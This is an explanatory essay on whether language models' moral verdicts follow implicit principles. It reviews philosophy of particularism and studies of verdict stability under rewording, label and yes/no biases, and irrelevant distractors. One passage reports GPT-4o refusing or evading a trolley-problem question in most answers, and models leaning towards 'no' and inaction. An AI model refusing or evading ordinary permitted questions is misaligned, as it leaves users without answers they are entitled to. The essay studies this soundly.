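# Do language models' moral verdicts follow implicit principles?

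## What is at issue when we ask whether a model's verdicts follow principles?

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, moral questions as well as practical ones. A model can answer with a verdict, calling an act right, wrong or permissible, or picking the worse of two acts. Engineers did not write these verdicts one by one, and the program contains no table of moral rules, but the verdicts may still follow a pattern. Philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether that pattern amounts to a set of moral principles, acquired in training without anyone spelling them out, or whether something looser accounts for it.

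Suppose Maya promises to drive her neighbour to the airport, then stays in bed because she feels like it. Most people would call that wrong. Now suppose she sets out on time but finds a cyclist bleeding at the roadside and takes him to hospital, and the neighbour misses the flight. She has still broken her promise and may owe the neighbour an apology, but she did the right thing. If instead the neighbour got the promise by threatening to hurt her dog, Maya does nothing wrong by staying in bed, and she owes no apology.

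Someone who judges all of this well may be applying principles: breaking a promise counts against an act, saving a life counts more strongly in favor of one, and a promise given under threat does not bind. She may instead work out what matters in each situation afresh, without using a general rule. Or she may be relying on stories she remembers. Anyone who has grown up with novels and films has met the idle friend, the emergency on the road and the blackmailer, and knows how each story is supposed to turn out. All three kinds of judge give the same verdicts on Maya's three mornings. We could distinguish them only by testing them on further cases or examining how each reaches her answer.

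### Principles, and moral thought without them

A moral principle is a general statement linking a kind of feature to a moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two readings of such statements. On the absolute reading, "don't break your promises" means that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, whatever else favours it. Maya's trip to the hospital is a counterexample. On the contributory reading, the fact that an act breaks a promise counts against it, but its other features may outweigh this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a lie that saves a life. The lying makes the act worse, the rescue makes it better, and the act may well be right overall. Contributory principles do not specify how to weigh such features against each other. Some philosophers rank the principles by importance,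 and others leave the weighing to judgement.

Generalism is the view that moral thought depends on principles of one sort or the other. A generalist who asks why Maya should have got up on Friday will look for a principle about promises that covers her case. Particularists deny that moral thought depends on principles. A particularist thinks that this promise, made to this neighbour in these circumstances, is a complete explanation. More cautious particularists accept that a few true principles may exist, and claim only that a good judge can manage without them.

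Their main argument is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. The fact that a remark is funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. Maya's promise under threat appears to be a moral example, since it seems to give her no reason to drive to the airport. In the roadside emergency, her promise still gave her a reason, but a weightier one overrode it. Generalists can revise the principle so that a promise counts in favour of keeping it, provided nobody extracted it by threat and the promised act is not itself immoral. Particularists reply that the list of provisos has no obvious end. They also call the absence of a threat an enabling condition, meaning a background fact that is not itself a reason to keep the promise but is needed for the promise to be a reason.

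Even if holism is true, a model whose verdicts treat a feature as important in one case and irrelevant in the next may still be following a principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, generalists such as Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have pointed out that the context-dependence may itself be regular, with a limited number of features that can count and a limited number of conditions that determine when they count. McKeever and Ridge find such a view in Kant. On their reading, he holds that the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the moral law permits that happiness and the means to it, and otherwise counts for nothing.

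Philosophers largely dispute whether morality itself has principles, and the answer wouldn't settle whether a model uses principles to judge. A utilitarian may believe that a single principle explains why every right act is right and still advise people not to consult it when they decide what to do, just as "buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice. Similarly, particularists could be right about morality even if some model worked entirely by principles, in which case the model would go wrong wherever its principles had exceptions. A model could also reach its verdicts some other way even if generalists were right. Finally, a judge could apply a principle without being aware of it, as speakers often just hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules.

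Particularists need to explain how a judge without principles learns from experience. They say that people learn from earlier cases what to look out for, since a feature that mattered in one case might matter in another. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, also borrows from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes. People learn the word "bird" from typical features such as flight and feathers, and then apply it to penguins, which cannot fly but have enough of the other features. Perhaps people learn "right" the same way, from the typical features of right acts. Dancy's judge still attends to things that matter morally. A language model might do something cruder and reach its verdict by likeness to cases or phrasings in its training text, without anything that works as a general principle. Pattern matching over training cases, in this sense, is the main rival to the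 idea that models have implicit principles.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes the network's basic task as predicting the next word in a text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be words or parts of words.) Training adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, until its predictions are good. The trained network takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A chatbot selects one of these words, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

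Developers then train the network further. One standard method, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that fit people's preferences and penalises those that do not. Developers also write down how they want models to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call a "north star" for the company's systems. Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude. In training, Fortune (2026) reported, the model uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic has replaced an earlier version, a list of standalone principles, with a document that explains the reasons behind them, hoping that the model will generalise to situations the list did not cover. So some developers deliberately train on principles, but this training changes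 the network's weights and does not store the document inside it as a list of rules. Whether anything in the network now works like one of the document's principles is an open question.

The way a program turns probabilities into words affects every experiment. Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 80% and "permissible" 20% for some dilemma. If the program samples, which roughly means drawing its answer at random according to those odds, a researcher who asks once could get either answer, and two answers from separate conversations will contradict each other about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). A setting called the temperature controls how often the program chooses a word other than the most likely one. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found that changing the temperature alone could move the rate of violations by up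 to 48 percentage points. It is therefore safer to think of a model as having a spread of verdicts on a case than as having one, and to ask the same question many times.

Models also differ in what they write before the verdict. Some answer at once, while reasoning models first write a chain of thought, intermediate steps that often improve performance on hard problems. In a moral case, the chain of thought may cite a principle. But that citation is output like any other, so finding out whether the verdict depended on it takes a separate test.

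### Why reciting a principle shows little

A model that can state the principle about promises, with its exceptions, has shown very little, because its training text is full of such statements. The text is also full of cases that people have already judged. The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole has a large supply of everyday ones, in which people describe a quarrel from their own lives and strangers reply with one of a few fixed labels, such as YTA ("You're The Asshole") or NTA ("Not the Asshole"). Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, makes the same point about the tests that psychologists and philosophers have devised for humans. He told the UAB Reporter (2026) that models already know the questions, the answers and the commentary on the answers.

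Researchers have tried to get round this. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to retell the forum's dilemmas without its characteristic language. The study then asked the same model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and discarded every dilemma the model flagged even once, which left only 7.2%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with known training data. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot remove the problem, because a model may fail to recognise where a story came from and still base its verdict on many similar stories. Even a new post about who should pay for a wedding resembles many older ones.

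### Performance and competence

May co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature*, with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, that distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May says. He does not think that present systems have moral competence, though he allows that later ones might. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the *Nature* paper takes these terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from her use of it. The familiar gap in Chomsky's case is that people who know their grammar still make slips, whereas the worry about models is that they may give good answers by imitating moral reasoning, without the competence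 that would normally explain those answers.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) instead defines moral competence as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". This is less helpful here because it makes principles part of competence. The *Nature* paper's definition keeps the two separate. Under that definition, a judge of Dancy's kind could be fully competent without having any principles. A judge who held rigidly to "never break a promise" would have a principle but would fail to judge competently when it led them to leave the cyclist by the road.

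Researchers disagree about how far models fall short of competence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) accepts that inferring competence from performance raises deep questions, but argues that recent papers have overstated the empirical case against the models. When frontier models wrote marking schemes for the moral analysis of cases, their schemes captured 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that models can list what matters in a case, but it leaves open whether their verdicts depend on those considerations.

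### What a principle-follower should look like from outside

A system can be related to a rule in three ways. It conforms to the rule when its behaviour matches what the rule says, whatever produces that behaviour. It has tacit knowledge of the rule, in Martin Davies's (1990) sense, when the behaviour the rule describes is caused by an inner structure that is not written out as a rule and that meets certain further conditions. It represents the rule explicitly when it stores the rule itself and retrieves it to reach an answer, as older expert systems did. Neural networks keep no such store, so the serious disagreement about language models is over whether they ever have tacit knowledge of rules or only conform to them.

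Behaviour alone cannot decide that. It can show whether there is any regularity worth explaining, and there are four marks to look for.

One is stability under rewording. The verdict on Maya should be the same if she is called Tom, if the sentences come in another order, or if "promised" becomes "gave her word", because a principle about promises applies however the promise is phrased. Philosophers and engineers call this invariance, which means keeping the same answer under changes that should not matter morally.

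A model could be perfectly stable by calling everything wrong, so its verdicts must also respond selectively to the relevant features. The verdict should change when the neighbour's threat is added to the story, but not when Friday is changed to Thursday. May gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether a lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Libert and colleagues combine both requirements in what they call a coherent policy, a mapping from situations to verdicts that stays the same while the relevant features do and changes when they change in a decisive way.

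A model's priorities should also be consistent, so one that puts a stranger's life above a lift to the airport should not put the lift first in a similar case. At a minimum, its comparisons should be transitive. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C, because circular verdicts fit no ranking. Milder variation in priorities is harder to interpret, because contributory principles need not have a fixed order of importance, and someone who holds them may have to weigh them case by case.

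The last mark of a principle is that it extends to new cases. A principle about promises covers promises that nobody has written about, such as one made to a person who has since lost all memory of it and would be embarrassed by a reminder. A model that follows the principle should still handle such a case, whereas one that only matches cases to familiar ones should begin to fail at about this distance from its training text. Success would not rule out every alternative to principles, because Dancy's particularist also expects an experienced judge to see what matters in situations quite unlike those she has met before.

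## Does a model give the same verdict when the same case is worded differently?

Researchers can test whether a model's verdicts are stable under rewording without deciding which verdict is right. They give the model a story such as Maya's broken promise, record the verdict, change the wording and ask again. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Because a model's answers are sampled, the verdict can also change when the wording stays the same. The self-disagreement rate measures how often this happens, and researchers need it to judge how much of the flip rate is due to rewording.

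### Flips that the wording did not cause

Suppose a model calls an act wrong with probability p under one wording and q under another, and a researcher asks once under each. The answers differ if the first is "wrong" and the second is not, or the other way round, so the chance of a flip is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p and q are both 0.95, this comes to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the researcher sees the verdict flip 9.5% of the time even though the wording has no effect.

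Now suppose the new wording does matter and lowers q to 0.85. The flip rate rises to 18.5%. But the model now contradicts itself 25.5% of the time under the new wording and 9.5% under the old, an average of 17.5%. In general, the flip rate exceeds this average by exactly (p − q)², so a ten-point difference between p and q puts the flip rate only one point above the average. Asking many times under each wording and comparing p with q directly is better, though it requires more queries.

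Nino Scherrer and colleagues took roughly this approach in MoralChoice (2023), a survey of 28 models. Each scenario offers two actions. Some scenarios are clear, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and others are ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie. The researchers asked about each scenario in several question forms, with the actions in both orders, sampled repeatedly, and averaged the results. Most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, but some were uncertain even in clear ones because their answers depended on the form of the question. SaGE (2024), by Bonagiri and colleagues, compared the meaning of models' free-text answers to paraphrased moral questions and found that consistency and accuracy were separate problems.

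### Rewriting the story

The largest test of edits to the story itself is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, produce eleven altered versions of each of 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits retold the story without the forum's language, in the first or third person. The remaining edits went beyond rewording by adding cues meant to sway the judging model. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

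Four other models then judged every version, producing 129,156 verdicts on altered stories. The options were to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or to give no judgment. The models also judged each original story three times. A flip is a verdict on an altered story that differs from the most common of those three. The table gives the flip rates and the share of originals on which the three verdicts were not all the same.

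| Model | Three verdicts on the original not identical | Surface edits | Point-of-view edits | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved | No set format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
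| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

The paper treats the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits as largely within the noise, since the models disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13% of cases. This overstates the noise, because self-disagreement was measured across three answers, while a flip means that one new answer differs from the most common of the three. When a model wavers between two verdicts, a new answer to the unaltered story would differ from the most common one only a third to two thirds as often as the first column suggests. If wording had no effect, we should therefore expect flips in roughly 3 to 5.5% of cases. Surface edits probably do change a few verdicts, most clearly in GPT-4.1, whose flip rate is nearly twice even the paper's own noise figure, but they may have no effect in DeepSeek V3. Any effect is small, and some of it may be legitimate, because deleting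 a sentence can remove a relevant fact.

The 24.3% for point-of-view edits is far outside the noise. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts survived the surface edits and flipped under these.

Whether this counts against the models depends on whether changing the point of view changes only the wording. A principle about promises applies to what Maya did, no matter who tells the story. But a judge has to work out what she did from the account, and a narrator who describes her own quarrel has a stake in it. Her choice of words may also reveal what she intended or whether she regrets it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their rewrites can alter how much agency a person seems to have, how prominent her intentions are and how close the reader feels to her. A model could apply the same principle to both versions and reach different verdicts because it inferred different facts from them.

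The results fit this explanation only partly. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator or only the other party became rarer, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one became more common. If models simply trusted a neutral report more than one from someone with a stake in the case, we would expect blame to move only away from the narrator.

The first-person rewrites suggest another cause. They kept the narrator as "I", yet verdicts still flipped in 21.3% of cases, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrites. The first-person rewrites removed the forum's language and asked "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question. The two questions differ because people can be at fault without being assholes, and a question about fault may lead a model to divide it among the people involved. The forum's phrasing may also steer a model towards the verdicts that the forum's users typically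 give, as pattern matching over training cases would predict. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the question fixed, have the model list the facts it takes as given in each version, and count a flip only when the lists match.

The last three columns of the table cover changes to the task, with the stories left unaltered. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate field where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the task format matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because this part used 100 stories split equally among four kinds of verdict, so GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one in half of them. Edits to the story also flipped those two verdicts about half the time. In the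 full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party alone, and these flipped only 8.9% of the time.

The 55% for answers without a set format needs even more caution. The models replied with free-form advice, which another model sorted into the five verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of these replies, they agreed on only 66.1% of them. About a fifth of the replies to unaltered stories contained no verdict. Verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, largely because models that weren't asked to judge tended to offer sympathy and practical suggestions, though they might well have blamed the narrator if asked.

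Instructions can also specify which criteria a model should use. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), all twelve models chose a third option in a dilemma less often when the prompt no longer listed ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict as criteria. Removing those criteria changes the question itself, so a principled judge might also answer differently.

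### Labels and the word "no"

Some changes, such as which option is labelled "Case 1", carry no moral information on any view. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must kill one of two groups. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier given such dilemmas to language models and reported human-like preferences, for instance for sparing people over pets. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had not balanced the order of the options. For example, old people and young people did not appear equally often as "Case 1", so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to have moral preferences.

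In one study, researchers balanced the options and then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The choice between the two groups changed in 53.2% of dilemmas for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and in 19.8% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Across sixteen versions of the prompt, the larger model gave the same answer every time in only 12.6% of dilemmas. The study did not report how often the models changed their answers when asked the identical question twice. However, changing the punctuation between parts of the prompt flipped about 11% of the larger model's answers, and repeating the question unchanged would be unlikely to flip many more, so the new labels account for at least some of the 19.8%.

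Oh and Demberg infer that the models cannot do complex moral reasoning, but their further results suggest a more limited conclusion, at least for the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. In pairs of options that differed in only one respect, they checked whether three versions of the prompt all produced the same choice. Random guessing would fail this check 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B failed it 70% of the time when the groups differed in gender, but only 22% when they differed in number and 16% when they differed in species. Someone who thinks that more lives matter more and that gender doesn't matter has no reason to choose between a man and a woman, and if forced to, might as well pick by label. When one option killed people and the other spared them, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. Llama 2 7B fell from 90% to 51%, about the rate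 expected from guessing, so its answers depended largely on the labels rather than the content.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found a similar problem with yes-or-no questions. Models tended to answer "no" to both of two opposite questions about the same dilemma, which is contradictory. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The question can be put as whether you leave the call to help, or as whether you stay on the call rather than help. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, and compared them with people, starting with a representative sample of 285 Americans who answered 22 dilemmas.

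The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, and most of them also favoured the answer "no", which people did not. Both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The bias towards inaction may reflect a moral view, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but the bias towards "no" cannot, because it leads the same model to recommend opposite actions when the question is reworded. A comparison of versions of Llama 3.1 with different training suggested that the biases come from the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias towards "no" on other kinds of question too, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

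A "no" in these tests could come from the word itself, its position among the printed answers, or a tendency not to endorse what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes using 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas and ten models. The method starts with pairs of opposite questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Both answers favour the act, so a consistent model would give them equally often. The difference, 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, measures the bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a pull towards "no". The underlying verdict is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, which is slightly in favour. Huang then varied the order of the answers and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

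Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking off, had a pull of −0.91, close to the maximum. Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from a lean towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, appeared almost free of bias on the paired questions. But with neutral labels its answers leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, which reversing the question alone would not have revealed.

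Even so, Huang found that the models had fairly stable judgements, which the yes-or-no format had distorted. Models rated the two actions on numerical scales and, separately, stated a decision in their own words for another model to classify. The two methods largely agreed, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas.

Refusals can also look like changes of verdict. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The model answered "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" 14% of the time and to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" 99% of the time. But 69% of its answers to the first question were refusals or evasions, so it usually hadn't reached the opposite verdict. The two questions also differ in meaning, because an act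 can be permissible without being what you should do.

Himmelreich also found self-disagreement that repeating a question on a single day would not reveal. The same version of GPT-4o, given the same prompt, said "yes" 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March. Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters around the model. Researchers who measure flips one week and self-disagreement the next may mistake such a change for an effect of wording.

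### Thinking modes and newer models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared instant answers with a light thinking mode in five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. In both modes, every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten pairs. Thinking changed each model's count by at most one, and two models went from ten matches to nine.

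Ten pairs are too few to show much. A model whose verdict flipped on a quarter of all such pairs would score ten out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), and would score nine more often than that. Madur's 100 scenarios are better evidence about the effect of thinking mode. Turning it on changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model, while verdicts varied in 0 to 7% of scenarios when the question was repeated three times in the same mode. Much of the difference between modes may therefore be noise.

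Other results for reasoning models are mixed. OpenAI's reasoning models said "yes" to Himmelreich's trolley question at least 86% of the time however he phrased it. In Huang's tests, extended reasoning reduced the largest biases towards particular words and positions but left others in place. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the task format changed.

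These tests used older models than those now in use. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four main models came out between September 2024 and April 2025, and Oh and Demberg's newest came out in July 2024. Huang tested the most recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. But by October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were available, and *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a study of how models rate people's motives, had used both. The best evidence on question format is therefore at least one release behind, and the large test of story edits is more than a year and a half behind. Huang left the stories unchanged, so the evidence on how 2026 models judge rewritten stories consists mainly of Madur's ten pairs. We can't assume that newer models do better, since neither release date nor size predicted which of Huang's models had the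 smallest biases.

### What stability can show

If a model gives the same verdict when a clear case is reworded, its verdicts depend on something in the story, and that regularity needs explaining. The larger models tested so far are mostly stable in this way when the questions are balanced, but Llama 2 7B is not. A model that matches cases to its training text would also be stable, however, because two wordings of Maya's story resemble the same earlier stories about broken promises.

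Training can also make a model's verdicts more stable without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small Google model for writing moral arguments that the model itself rated highly. On 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards, but its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced the order effect more than training did, to 2.1%, though four examples are unlikely to have given it moral principles.

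Instability is also weaker evidence against implicit principles than it looks, because it is concentrated in ambiguous cases, where contributory principles lead us to expect it. Suppose Maya's cyclist has only a sprained wrist, and the neighbour is flying to a job interview. The promise is a reason to drive on, and the injury is a reason to stop. Someone who accepts both principles may find the case nearly balanced, so a small difference in how it is described could change the verdict. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgements also shift with wording and order.

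In Huang's model of the yes-or-no bias, the chance that a language model favours an act is σ((θ + m)/s) under one wording and σ((θ − m)/s) under the other, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here θ is the language model's verdict on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the pull of the wording, and s measures how gradually the answers change as θ passes zero. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a language model with a firm verdict of θ = 0.9 favours the act more than 99% of the time under both wordings. With θ = 0.05, it favours the act 92% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. The same pull therefore has a noticeable effect on the answers only when the verdict is close to zero.

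The evidence for this pattern varies in strength. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts flipped most often after edits in cases where a model's verdicts were also inconsistent across repeated runs, but chance explains some of this. If a model gives a particular verdict 60% of the time both before and after an edit, its two answers will differ 48% of the time even though the edit had no effect. Huang's result is stronger evidence because it uses separate numerical ratings to measure how close a case is.

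If a model's verdict on a clear case changed with the wording, that would count against its following principles, since no plausible principle about promises makes it wrong for Maya to stay in bed under one wording and excusable under another. A change in a close case counts only against the more ambitious claim that the model has a complete set of priorities that settles every conflict, whatever the wording.

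## Do irrelevant details or a user's opinion change the verdict?

Suppose a model reads a short story about a pleasant breakfast, or about a drunk who grabs your sleeve at a railway station, and then has to judge Maya for staying in bed after promising her neighbour a lift. Neither story is relevant to her promise, so if the verdict on her changes, something morally irrelevant has affected it. Unlike rewording, this test adds to the description of the case without changing it. Researchers have added emotional stories, background details, small talk and the user's own opinion, and the effects range from no measurable change to a shift of about 36 percentage points.

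### Making sure the addition is irrelevant

The test assumes that the addition makes no moral difference, and checking this requires a moral judgement. For example, rain is irrelevant to whether Maya should have got up, unless it made the road dangerous. If holism is true, a feature that doesn't matter in one case may matter in another, so no fixed list of irrelevant features will work for every case.

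Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took their stories from a database of short texts that readers had rated as pleasant or unpleasant. They removed by hand any story that taught a moral lesson or described an event extreme enough to excuse someone from their usual duties, such as a death in the family. They put the word "Later" after each story to separate it in time from what followed. They acknowledge that deciding whether a story is irrelevant is still a matter of judgement.

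Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 add details to the cases in their benchmark, MORPH-1K. They accepted each new version only if the share of morally loaded words was smaller than in the original, according to a dictionary that scores words for moral content. Two experts reviewed 30 of the altered cases and agreed almost entirely that the added details were irrelevant.

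Even so, one of their examples is questionable. In it, Anika Patel's family meets every year to divide up the care of elderly relatives, and she wants to hire an agency instead. The added details are a ticking clock, a spoon tapping a glass, and Anika's job as a nurse. Mentioning her job would not obviously be a mistake, since her training might give her more reason to do some of the caring herself, or her shifts might give her less.

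### Emotional stories before the question

Shaw and colleagues tested three small open models and GPT-4.1 with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories. They first used MoralChoice and, instead of sampling answers, read off the probability that each model gave to the two actions, which avoids most of the noise that complicates flip rates. If one action keeps a moral rule, such as "do not deceive", and the other breaks it, their measure is

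p(keeps) / (p(keeps) + p(breaks)),

averaged over both orders of the options. The table gives the results for clear scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
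| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama 3.2 3B's score fell by almost 30 points after unpleasant stories, but it also fell by 20 points after neutral ones, such as one about untangling one's hair after a party. Most of the drop therefore came from adding any story to the prompt, and only about nine points came from the story being unpleasant. Perhaps the extra text led this small model to choose answers by their letter rather than their content, which would pull its score towards 50% because the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. Qwen3 4B gives better evidence of an emotional effect, since its score didn't fall after neutral stories but fell by 12 points after unpleasant ones. GPT-4.1's score fell by only about one point.

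In ambiguous scenarios, no model's average moved by much more than five points, but the verdicts may have been less stable than this suggests. Both options in such a scenario usually break some rule, so a shift from honesty towards kindness would lower the figure for one rule and raise it for another, and the two changes would mostly cancel out in the average.

The wording of the question also makes these results harder to interpret. The question was "Which of the following would you do?", and the story before it was also about "you". A model could interpret this as a request to predict how someone would behave after a nasty encounter, and a bad mood is relevant to that prediction. When the researchers turned on Qwen3 4B's reasoning, one chain of thought followed this interpretation, suggesting that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" because of a messy roommate. Asking what the person should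 do would have tested moral judgement better.

The other two benchmarks asked the models to judge what someone else had done. For 500 everyday acts from Norm Bank, a collection of people's moral judgements, unpleasant stories raised the average probability of "It's wrong" from 12% to 33% in Qwen3 4B and from 33% to 50% in Gemma 3 4B. They also raised it from 29% to 33% in GPT-4.1, but neutral stories raised it to 35%, so the unpleasantness did not cause the increase.

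Shaw and colleagues emphasise that, on 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, unpleasant stories made the models more likely to blame everyone, with the largest rise, from 0% to 7%, in Gemma 3 4B. But Qwen3 4B shifted much further towards leniency. Its probability of blaming the narrator alone fell from 49% with no story to 12% after an unpleasant one, and to between 22% and 23% after pleasant and neutral ones. Qwen3 4B thus became harsher about everyday acts but far more lenient towards people describing their quarrels, which is hard to explain as the effect of something like a bad mood. None of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed in probability by more than three percentage points.

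The researchers also used a program to score the models' explanations of these verdicts for five kinds of moral value, such as fairness and loyalty. The scores typically shifted by less than 2%, so the verdicts could change a good deal while the values in the explanations stayed much the same.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context had mixed results. In the clear MoralChoice scenarios, the instruction cut Qwen3 4B's drop after unpleasant stories from 12 points to two, but Llama 3.2 3B still fell by 31 points. Unpleasant pictures, such as one of garbage, had much weaker effects than stories. They moved the two small models that could process images by less than two points.

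### Picking out what matters in a cluttered case

Researchers can also test whether a model can pick out the morally relevant features of a case from the irrelevant ones, an ability they call moral sensitivity. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that only a third tested moral sensitivity in any form. Three quarters of the papers compared models' judgements with a reference answer, and 41% checked whether the judgements were consistent. By the survey's assessment, someone had already selected the relevant facts for the model in all but one paper. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar liken this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. This exaggerates, because a judge who has all the relevant facts about Maya and the cyclist must still weigh them, but the evidence did have this gap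 when the survey's searches ended in July 2025.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues compared six models with members of the public. Both groups listed up to five relevant features of a case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information that would help. Almost 1,200 other people then compared the answers in pairs. One experiment used twelve published cases, in which the relevant facts are easy to spot. Another used twelve new cases with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. In one of these, Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and inspects the home of a family that has offered to take a cat. It is a warm day, a train passes, and boxes cover the floors. The family's three young children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat. Respondents had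 to say what else, if anything, he should do, and a good answer has to take the children into account.

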